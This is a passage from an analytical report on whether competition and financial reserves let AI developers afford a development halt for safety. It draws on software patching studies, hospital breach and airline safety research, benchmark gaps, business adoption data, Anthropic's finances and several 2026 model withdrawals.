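| What stopped | All features unrelated to privacy, safety or security | Most planned launches | No general halt |
| Commercial result | Revenue more than quadrupled, mostly because of the pandemic | Revenue grew 19%, few customers left, fewer new ones arrived | Revenue kept growing, but there was no halt to test |

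### The freezes nobody remembers

The freezes at Zoom and Okta are well documented partly because they went well. A small firm that lost its customers after a three-month freeze would have no reason to publicize it. These two cases show that a firm with rivals can survive a freeze, but not how often such firms do.

Both companies also paused after a public failure, when carrying on as before risked losing customers. Large customers had banned Zoom, and Okta's were asking McKinnon how he would prevent another breach. Pausing helped each company keep its customers. A firm that pauses to look for a danger nobody has noticed yet will find the pause harder to justify, because its customers see only the delay and may even take it as a sign that something is wrong.

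Each company also announced at the start that the halt would last 90 days. Customers who wanted a missing feature knew roughly how long they would wait, and investors could estimate the cost. An open-ended halt would give a rival's sales staff a much better argument for switching.

Three months is also a short time for a company like Okta, whose customers signed contracts for a year or more. Zoom sold many of its subscriptions by the month, so those customers could leave during the freeze, but new users were arriving faster than any rival could take existing ones. A firm with monthly customers and ordinary demand would be a better test of whether a freeze loses customers to rivals.

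## What statistical studies find about competition and safety

Economists have used data on software flaws, hospital data breaches and airline accidents to study whether competition usually makes firms more careful or less. They measured smaller precautions than halting development, such as how quickly a firm fixes a known flaw.

### Flaws that several vendors share

When someone reports a security flaw, the vendor writes an update, called a patch, to remove it. Users remain exposed until the patch arrives, so the number of days the vendor takes is a rough measure of its care.

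The same flaw often turns up in several companies' products, for instance because they use the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, measured the effect of competition by comparing patching times for flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. Their data, from 2000 to 2003, covered many kinds of software.

They separated two kinds of pressure to patch quickly. Suppose two database companies have the same flaw and one fixes it within a week. The other company's customers can see that it is slow, and may hold that against it when they next buy. Now suppose a database and an e-mail program share a flaw. The two companies don't compete for sales, but once the e-mail company releases its patch, attackers can study it and learn how to break into the database, so the database company still has to hurry. Vendors rarely patch on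 the same day, which gives attackers time to do this. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on 8.4 million computers, reports that when two programs shared flawed code, the median gap between their patches was 11 days and the longest was 118.

Arora and colleagues found that competition within the same market and the threat that another affected vendor will reveal a flaw both affect patching. In an earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated that competition brought a patch forward by about 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by about 24.

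In the same version, a product with 10% higher sales got its patches about 2.5 days sooner. This makes sense, since a patch takes about the same work to write however many people use it. But a company in a crowded market can have high sales without a high market share.

These results count against the idea that rivalry makes software companies careless, but they may overstate the effect of rivals. A flaw that affects many vendors probably gets more publicity, and outsiders may press all of them to fix it by the same date. Publicity and outside pressure could account for some of the 52 days.

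### Browsers, where fewer rivals meant faster patches

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found nearly the opposite for web browsers. Browser makers patched security flaws about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor, after controlling for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, its maker and the date. The study covered 586 flaws that security researchers reported to the makers of Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and that the makers patched, between 2007 and 2016. Patches took 100 days on average, and the number of browsers with more than 0.5% of the market varied between four and eight over that decade.

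Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from the traffic they send to search engines. In Jo's model of such a market, each of n equal firms invests in security in proportion to

√((1 − B)(n − 1)/n²)

where B is the share of users who will never switch. A firm with no rivals invests nothing, because better security wouldn't bring it any more users. If two firms would each invest 100, four would invest 87 each and eight would invest 66, since each has less chance of winning the users who are willing to move. Loyal users reduce the effort further. If half of all users never switch, every firm invests about 29% less.

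Under the model, both patching studies could be right. Having some competition may matter a lot, as Arora and colleagues found, while going from four competitors to eight makes each firm slightly less careful.

Jo also found that the benefit of having fewer competitors shrinks or reverses for a browser with more than 40% of the market, but the evidence for this is weak. In the simpler of two statistical methods, losing a competitor made patches 3.6 days slower for a dominant browser and 5.4 days faster for others, but the difference could easily be chance. The other method gave a statistically significant difference, but it also implied that browser makers take longer to patch severe flaws than minor ones, which contradicts the paper's other results.

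Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the study mostly describes how Microsoft behaved as the market around it changed. The number of competitors is the same for every flaw reported in a given quarter, so there are only 40 quarters to compare, and much else about browsers changed during them. The study leaves out flaws that nobody ever patched, which might be the worst cases of neglect. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reached the same conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018, but the first study covers most of those years.

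Having one competitor more or less affected patch times much less than some other factors did. Firefox, which is open source, got its patches about 25 days faster than the other browsers. Patches came around 50 days sooner when the researchers who found a flaw published it on schedule rather than late. Some of that difference may arise because fast patches lead to early publication, since these researchers often publish once a patch is out. But *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, which uses different data, also concludes that disclosure speeds up patches. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that pressure from legislation does too.

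### Care that customers can't see

Customers can look up when a patch came out, but they have a much harder time judging how well a company guards their data. Competition seems to do data protection more harm than good.

*Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* (Hydari, Gaynor and Telang, 2012) studied about 200 data breaches at US hospitals between 2006 and 2011. It measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the competitors' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal hospitals score 1,000. Hydari (2014) reports that a market scoring 100 points higher had 5% fewer breaches on average. That is a large effect, because going from eleven equal hospitals to ten adds only 91 points.

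The study's explanation is that hospitals with more rivals move money from data protection to things patients notice. But it compares different places, not the same hospitals before and after a rival arrived. Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in big cities, where they may be more attractive to thieves or quicker to report a breach.

In *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson matched 761 US hospitals and found that breaches didn't affect patients' choices in the short term. Over three years, though, repeated breaches reduced visits and admissions. The loss was significantly larger in competitive markets and too small to detect elsewhere. Competition therefore gave hospitals a reason to prevent breaches, but the losses came slowly enough that a manager who had to balance this year's budget could ignore them.

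Cao, Cheng and Liao (2023) looked beyond hospitals in a more recent study, *The Impact of Competitive Threats from the Product Market on Data Breaches*. They examined breaches from 2005 to 2018 and found that firms facing stronger competitive threats were more likely to have a breach. They also found more breaches at firms with a chief information or technology officer. This is probably because firms with a lot of valuable data both hire such officers and attract attackers, not because hiring one causes breaches. Valuable data could also explain the link between competition and breaches.

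### Profits and accidents at airlines

Airlines have a longer safety record than software companies, and their accidents are hard to hide. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, predicted its accident rate the following year. Because the margin came from the year before, the cost of those accidents couldn't have lowered it.

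A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years, which makes it less likely that the link exists simply because some airlines have good managers who make them both profitable and safe.

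The link was strongest at smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, though the data were too limited to prove that the groups differed. The contrast was sharper for incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while large airlines reported more incidents as their profits rose. The difference may arise because large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, or because government inspectors watch them more closely.

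A later study by Madsen, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The riskiest airlines were therefore those close to their target, where a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Rose's method could detect accidents rising or falling steadily with profit, but not a peak in the middle. Both studies link unusually good financial performance to greater safety, but their findings differ for airlines doing unusually badly.

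Rose recorded each airline's size but not its share of any market. Size doesn't show how much competition an airline faces, since even a small airline can be the only one on its routes. The best evidence on competition comes from 1978, when the US government began to let airlines set their own fares and enter each other's routes. Many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance.

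Accident risk did not rise after airlines were deregulated in 1978, according to Rose's data. Her earlier paper, *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), found weak evidence that accident rates had fallen below their previous trend. Fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 afterwards, according to the Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*. Cato is a think tank that favours deregulation, and these averages prove little because better aircraft had been making flying safer for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration also kept regulating safety after the airlines gained commercial freedom. The episode suggests that an industry can become much more competitive without becoming less safe, at least when a regulator sets minimum safety standards.

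### Why a fast patch is not a halt

A few engineers can write a patch while everyone else keeps working on new features, so a company could respond to its rivals by patching 52 days faster without ever considering a halt to feature work. It might even patch quickly to avoid a halt, because customers who see prompt repairs are less likely to demand anything more drastic.

Days to patch also measures only how quickly a company fixes flaws that someone has already reported. Most of Microsoft's effort in 2002 went into looking for unreported flaws, so it would be a poor measure of the benefit. A flaw that engineers found and removed before release would never appear in the data, and finding hundreds at once could create a queue of repairs that made the company look slower.

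Accident rates are an even less direct measure of the decision to stop. They reflect thousands of choices about maintenance, training and when to replace old aircraft. The closest equivalent to a stand-down would be an airline voluntarily grounding its fleet for two months of inspections, which neither Rose nor Madsen studied. An airline could spend generously on maintenance and still refuse to ground any planes, because the lost ticket sales would cost far more than the maintenance.

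The data also don't include any browser as dominant as Windows was on the desktop. The highest concentration in Jo's figures implies that no browser ever had more than about 76% of the market, compared with about 94% for Windows. Jo's results therefore provide some evidence about the difference between having four rivals and eight, but very little about the difference between having a few and almost none.

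To answer the question, a study would need to list firms that had found a serious problem, including those that decided not to stop. It would then compare how long each firm paused, how easily its customers could leave, and how many did.

### Profit margin or market share

Profit margin and market share often go together, as they did at Microsoft, so their effects are easy to confuse. The hospitals in concentrated markets may have protected data better because they had no rivals to distract them, or because they were richer. Rose measured profit but not market share, and Jo measured concentration but not profit, so neither study can separate the two effects.

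Financial slack predicts care slightly better than competition does in these studies. The direction of competition's effect varies by study. Rivals sped up patching across the software industry, slowed it slightly among browsers, were associated with more data breaches at hospitals, and made no visible difference to airline accidents. In Rose's data, higher profits were associated with fewer accidents, even in comparisons of good and bad years at the same airline. But that evidence comes from one industry and is weak for the largest firms, and Madsen's results contradict it for firms in serious trouble.

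The kind of slack a firm has also matters. Rose also looked at working capital, which is what a company could quickly turn into cash minus the bills it must soon pay. More working capital went with fewer incidents at medium-sized airlines but more incidents at small and large ones. A firm that is losing money but has plenty of cash, as Okta did, may therefore behave quite differently from Rose's profitable airlines.

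## How closely AI developers compete, and what they have in reserve

The studies of browsers, hospitals and airlines couldn't separate the effect of rivals from the effect of money. For AI developers, there is enough information to look at each in turn. The leading models perform almost equally well, and many businesses pay for more than one. Anthropic has more than three times the cash that Microsoft had in 2002, but it also has contracts that it would have to keep paying throughout a halt.

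### How far two months would set a developer back

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Models tend to reach a benchmark's ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the benchmark is then no longer useful for measuring progress. The organisation's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. A simple average wouldn't work, because some tests are much harder than others. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 78% of the problems in a mock mathematics competition but only 19% of those in FrontierMath, a much harder collection. The index adjusts for difficulty, so models that took different tests can be compared.

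Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record with 169. By 17 November OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as the joint leaders.

Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a two-month halt delays a developer's next model by two months, it sets the developer back about 2.3 points (14 × 2/12). Progress has been faster lately. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and 15 months later the record had risen 24 points above that, or about 19 points a year. At that rate, a two-month delay sets a developer back 3.2 points.

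The table compares this loss with recent gaps between developers. The score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| | Points | Months of progress at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a two-month halt | 2.3 | 2.0 |
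| GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0 | about 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 6.9 |

If Anthropic had halted for two months while preparing Fable 5.2 and released a model 2.3 points weaker, that model would still have beaten GPT-6 Astra. But about a week later Anthropic would have been 2.3 points behind OpenAI instead of level with it. No developer has a lead it could count on keeping through a halt. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this situation leads teams to cut their precautions.

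A gap of 2.3 points is also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In one of Epoch AI's data files, Claude Fable 5 scores 161, with a range of 158 to 169. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the gaps may be more reliable than the scores. But Epoch's estimates also change. Lee scored Fable 5.1 at 164, and Mantell and Stewart later scored it at 166.

Which developer leads also depends on the task. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it was well ahead in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a late-November benchmark of commercially valuable work but called it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, ranked the model second. A customer who mainly wants help with programming might therefore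 have no reason to leave a developer that fell two or three points behind on the overall index.

### Anthropic overtakes OpenAI among businesses

Ramp is a finance company that provides US businesses with company cards and bill payment. For its Ramp AI Index, it counts how many of these customers paid for an AI product or service each month, identifying the purchases from suppliers' names and the details on receipts and invoices. By October 2026, the index covered more than 85,000 businesses, according to Ramp (2026).

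In January 2026, 19.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. By April, Anthropic was ahead, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). In June, Ramp changed its method to capture more of large companies' spending, and both developers' shares were higher in its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). That release gives figures for May and the change since April, so the revised April figures can be calculated.

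| Month | Ramp's method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Original | 7.9% | about 32% |
| December 2025 | Original | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | Original | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April 2026 | Revised | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May 2026 | Revised | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Under the revised method, OpenAI was still slightly ahead in April and Anthropic passed it in May. Comparing the original April figures with later ones shows OpenAI gaining seven points that came from the new method, so figures from before and after June shouldn't go on the same graph.

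The index counts customers, not spending, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the April result on similar grounds in Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), saying that its big contracts are "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". Ramp does count invoices, but its sample probably includes few of the very largest companies. The index also misses free use and employees' personal accounts. Google's share of 4.5% is almost certainly too low, because many businesses get its Gemini models bundled with e-mail and document software.

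Despite these flaws, the index shows that a developer can lose its lead within months. VentureBeat (2026) credits Anthropic's rise mainly to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. By contrast, IBM's OS/2 never got past 10% of the market against Windows.

The timing of Anthropic's rise also suggests that customers don't follow the Epoch index closely. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a score of 155.6, and Claude Opus 4.7 came out ten weeks later with 156.3. Yet Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 15 percentage points between January and April, even as users complained of outages, usage limits and worse answers. If customers accepted so small an improvement while the product was selling well, a two-month delay might not drive many of them away either. But a developer whose product is already losing popularity can't count on customers to wait.

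### How easily customers can leave

Customers can leave a developer most easily if they already pay one of its rivals. In January, 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, twice as many as a year earlier, and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that paid either developer in spring paid both. Combined with the original April figures, this implies that about 23% of all businesses on Ramp paid both, or roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers and 70% of OpenAI's.

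These customers can quickly move a lot of work from one supplier to another, and can move it back just as quickly. AI developers charge by the token, a small piece of text. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's share of spending on tokens among a sample of Ramp's customers rose by nine percentage points in four weeks, while OpenAI's fell by about the same amount.

Ramp's reports on customer switching seem inconsistent. In January it ruled out a wave of firms leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, because about 4% of each developer's customers were cancelling every month. In May it reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Both may be right if many firms added Anthropic as a second supplier and dropped the first one later. OpenAI's share fell between January and April, which is consistent with this explanation.

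The 4% rate is very high for business software. A developer that loses 4% of its customers a month loses about 8% in two months and 39% in a year, before counting any new ones. Okta lost only about 5% of its existing business in a year, though small subscriptions exaggerate the difference because Okta measured money and Ramp counts customers. An AI developer that stopped winning new customers would shrink noticeably within a quarter, even if the halt itself caused no existing customers to leave.

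Switching models takes little technical work. Models from different developers take instructions in ordinary language and return text or code, and a program written for one can often use another after small changes. Some firms use a router, a service that can send each request to any of hundreds of models. Ramp considers switching models much easier than replacing the software that holds a company's customer records or accounts. Uber, which spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, was testing OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, as a hedge against relying on Claude Code.

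Some things do discourage customers from switching. A company that has connected a model to its internal systems must adjust its instructions, retrain its staff, and test a replacement before trusting it. Habit or loyalty may also matter. According to VentureBeat, Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian thought Codex was roughly as good as Claude Code and cheaper, yet businesses kept choosing Claude Code. He wondered whether the choice had become partly a matter of identity after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

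Long contracts protect AI developers less than they protected Okta or Microsoft. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could cut their spending or stop, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp comes from 1% of those businesses. Most of that 1% are technology and finance firms backed by venture capital, which are probably the quickest to try a competitor's model. A halt could therefore hurt a developer more by annoying a few hundred of these customers than by annoying thousands of ordinary firms.

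Anthropic has already given way to customers once, when it dropped an unpopular policy on keeping users' data with the release of Fable 5.1. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, attributed the change to Anthropic's need to make money.

A shortage of computing power may do more than contracts to keep customers from leaving. VentureBeat reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic was turning away business because it couldn't serve everyone. Customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic then would have faced usage limits. If every developer is short of capacity, a rival can take only some of the customers of a developer that pauses. This protection is temporary, though, because Anthropic and others have ordered enormous amounts of new computing power.

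### Cheaper models that anyone can run

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone with suitable computers can run them. The best of these open-weight models score about the same on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the gap is similar in other fields, the developer of the best closed model could halt for two months and stay ahead of the open-weight models, but they would catch up if it halted for seven.

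Few American businesses use open-weight models in place of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) estimated the use of open-weight models from payments to platforms that offer access to many models. Only 5.8% of the businesses that bought AI paid such a platform in June, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cheap models matter more through their effect on prices. OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices in the summer, and by the time of Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) the average price of a token was 41% below its March peak. Some companies had made the developers' own cheaper models the default for their staff because they did the job well enough. For that kind of work, a delay to the newest model makes no difference, just as a delay to the newest Windows made none to people still running Windows 95 in 2002. But the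 newest models still bring in most of the money, so a developer would lose significant revenue if its best customers went elsewhere for them.

### Anthropic's cash and its computing contracts

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of the first half of 2025, and its operations generated $3.93 billion in net cash, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). It spent only $482 million of that on equipment and buildings, because it rents most of its computing power.

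The prospectus also reports a loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, but nearly all of it is an accounting entry. Investors had lent Anthropic money that they could exchange for shares, and the amount it formally owed them rose with the company's estimated value. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million between April and June, its first in the six quarters shown. Computing cost it 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025.

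Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Parekh, though Tully gives $122 billion. It had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding, so it still had nearly all of that money.

Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and adds that businesses may use less AI in summer. This is some evidence that falling slightly behind can sharply slow a developer's growth without shrinking its business.

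Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it holds in cash. Tully counts seven contracts for computing and equipment worth $630 billion. Anthropic must pay 70% of that, or about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. An earlier draft listed $518 billion, and Parekh puts the total at around $800 billion. The totals probably differ because of how optional purchases were counted. The largest items in the draft were $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing than it promised, it must pay the difference, so a halt could leave it paying a direct competitor for computing it doesn't use.

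Other contracts are easier to leave, but not quickly enough to help in a short halt. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Inter Capital, an investment firm. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a two-month halt, it would still be paying for a month after the halt ended.

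Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. If half of that went on developing new models and the rest on answering customers' requests, halting development for two months would have a direct cost of roughly $1.9 billion in idle computers. That is 1.4% of Anthropic's cash, compared with less than 1% for Microsoft's stand-down. The share spent on development is a guess, and the cost will grow as new data centres open.

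A developer that pauses training can, however, use many of the same chips to serve customers. If it has been turning customers away, the extra revenue could cover much of the cost of the pause. Microsoft had no such option in 2002, because its engineers couldn't produce anything else to sell while they were looking for flaws.

### What a delay does to a company growing this fast

The larger cost would come from lost growth. At 45% a quarter, Anthropic's revenue grows 28% in two months. If a halt stopped that growth for two months and it then resumed at the old rate, revenue would stay about 22% below its previous path for as long as that rate lasted. Microsoft's server business was growing 16% a year while its new version was delayed, so the same interruption would have left its revenue 2.4% below its previous path. The 22% shortfall is close to a worst case for Anthropic, since many customers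 are still discovering existing products and the company expects its growth to slow.

Anthropic would struggle to pay for its computing contracts without growing. If the $441 billion falls due evenly over seven to ten years, it must pay between $44 billion and $63 billion a year. Its revenue is about $67 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stayed at that level, the payments would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it, leaving little for salaries and other expenses. A two-month halt wouldn't end Anthropic's growth, but a halt that led its largest customers to settle on another AI supplier might.

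Investors could react before customers do. Tully reported that Anthropic expected to raise another $100 billion by selling shares to the public. If a halt shortly before the sale lowered the share price by 10%, Anthropic would have to sell shares otherwise worth $111 billion to raise the same amount. Existing owners would lose the $11 billion difference, which is almost six times the estimated cost of the idle computers. Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% on news of the slower third quarter, according to Mowshowitz. A 4% fall is at least $60 billion on the $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion valuation that Parekh says some investors were discussing. But a company with $131.7 billion in hand could also postpone the sale, and wouldn't need new money to get through two months.

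### OpenAI's and Google's reserves

OpenAI's finances are harder to assess because it is not expected to sell shares to the public until 2027 and hasn't published a prospectus. It closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. By then 900 million people used ChatGPT every week, and businesses provided a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI told Axios that it expected to earn more than Anthropic in 2026, though such comparisons are unreliable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's accounting method makes its revenue look larger when compared with that of companies that subtract their partners' share.

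Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that OpenAI had 16 cents of annual revenue for every dollar it had raised, and Anthropic 37 cents. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's obligations at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those plans may have changed since, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much it could cancel. It probably has enough cash for a short halt but depends more than Anthropic on investors' goodwill.

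Google's position is most like Microsoft's in 2002. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and could pay for a halt in AI work without outside funding. Its business customers often get Gemini as part of a package they would keep anyway, so they have no separate subscription to cancel. Google also trailed Anthropic and OpenAI on the Epoch index for most of 2026 without any threat to its survival. Still, it has chosen to rely on outside money for its AI expansion and plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A halt could also hurt its main business, because people who switch to a rival's chatbot may use Google's search engine less.

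Anthropic's cash reserves equal almost two years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, compared with about 16 months for Microsoft in 2002. But Microsoft had earned its reserves from products that customers could hardly avoid buying, and it kept adding to them every month during the stand-down. Anthropic's reserves come almost entirely from investors who expect it to grow. Two of the largest, Amazon and Google, are also among its main business partners, according to PitchBook. Their reaction to a halt would matter more than any ordinary shareholder's, although as owners they would also lose if they made the halt more damaging.

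## What happened when AI developers stopped in 2026

Three halts in 2026 provide some evidence of how customers and investors treat an AI developer that stops something. From April, Anthropic kept its most capable model, Claude Mythos, off general sale. In June the US government forced the company to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. None of these halts obviously damaged the developer's business, but all were narrow, and both companies kept selling their older models throughout.

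### Anthropic keeps Mythos off general sale

When Anthropic introduced Mythos, it argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Mythos was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. This was a pause in release, not in training. In June the company began selling Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called even that release "deliberately more conservative" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The public waited about two months for a version of Mythos, roughly as long as Microsoft's stand-down lasted.

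Withholding a release should hurt a developer sooner than pausing training. Ramp reported that Anthropic's share of the businesses in its index rose by 3.8 percentage points in April, while OpenAI's fell by 2.9. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 that spring and offered free use of Codex, and in May Ramp asked whether this would reverse the trend, but Anthropic gained another 2.5 points that month. Anthropic's half-year total and third-quarter growth imply that its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

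Anthropic probably gave up few sales, because it was already turning business away for lack of computing power. An expensive new model would have needed the same chips as the existing ones.

Business demand for the strongest model was also weak. In the month after Fable 5 came back on sale in July, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that companies bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models. Ramp blamed Fable's price of about $10 per million tokens, twice Sol's. Anthropic's policy on keeping users' data may also have put businesses off, and some users complained that the model had got worse since June.

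These sales figures suggest that Anthropic lost little by holding Mythos back, but not that every developer could hold back a model with so little loss. Withholding Sol would have put almost a quarter of OpenAI's business revenue from models at risk.

Anthropic was also ahead of its rivals. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at Futurum Group, regarded the company as the clear leader in June. If no rival sold anything as capable as Mythos, customers who wanted that capability could not buy it elsewhere. This fits the race models, in which a developer with a lead can be more cautious. But the market was contested, and most of Anthropic's customers already paid OpenAI as well.

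The restriction may even have helped sales. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, mocked Anthropic for describing its product as a munition in every press release and treating this as a brand. Announcing that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises it. A developer that paused quietly, or because its model was faulty, would not get this benefit.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

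On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order applied even to foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone, and it did so that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

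Anthropic objected to this halt, so the episode can't show whether a developer would dare to pause voluntarily, only what happens when customers lose models they already use. In some ways it was harsher than a voluntary pause would be. Zoom and Okta told customers that their freezes would last 90 days, while Anthropic's customers got no notice and no end date.

But they could blame the government. Roytburg reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling Fable's disputed ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. A developer that chose to switch off its models would probably get less sympathy.

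The lost revenue was probably small. Suppose Fable would have brought in 11.4% of Anthropic's revenue in June, matching its later share of business spending, and no customers switched to another Claude model. Nineteen days without Fable would then have cost about $280 million at the second quarter's average daily revenue, or $400 million at the third quarter's. Even the higher figure is only 3.4% of second-quarter revenue. The true loss was almost certainly lower, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable had been on sale for less than two weeks, too short a time for many businesses to depend on it.

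A customer who has lost access once may also decide never to rely on one supplier again. The Pentagon, which fell out with Anthropic early in the year over how the military could use its models, announced in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Roytburg. The Pentagon left over contract terms, not because the models had become unavailable. Still, a huge and bureaucratic customer moved most of its work within a few months, and a company that lost Fable overnight had a similar reason to divide its work among several suppliers.

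The order also created problems that a voluntary pause wouldn't. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of AI users. If Anthropic did lose business over the summer, some of the loss may have been due to these worries and not to the 19 days.

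### OpenAI pauses part of its training

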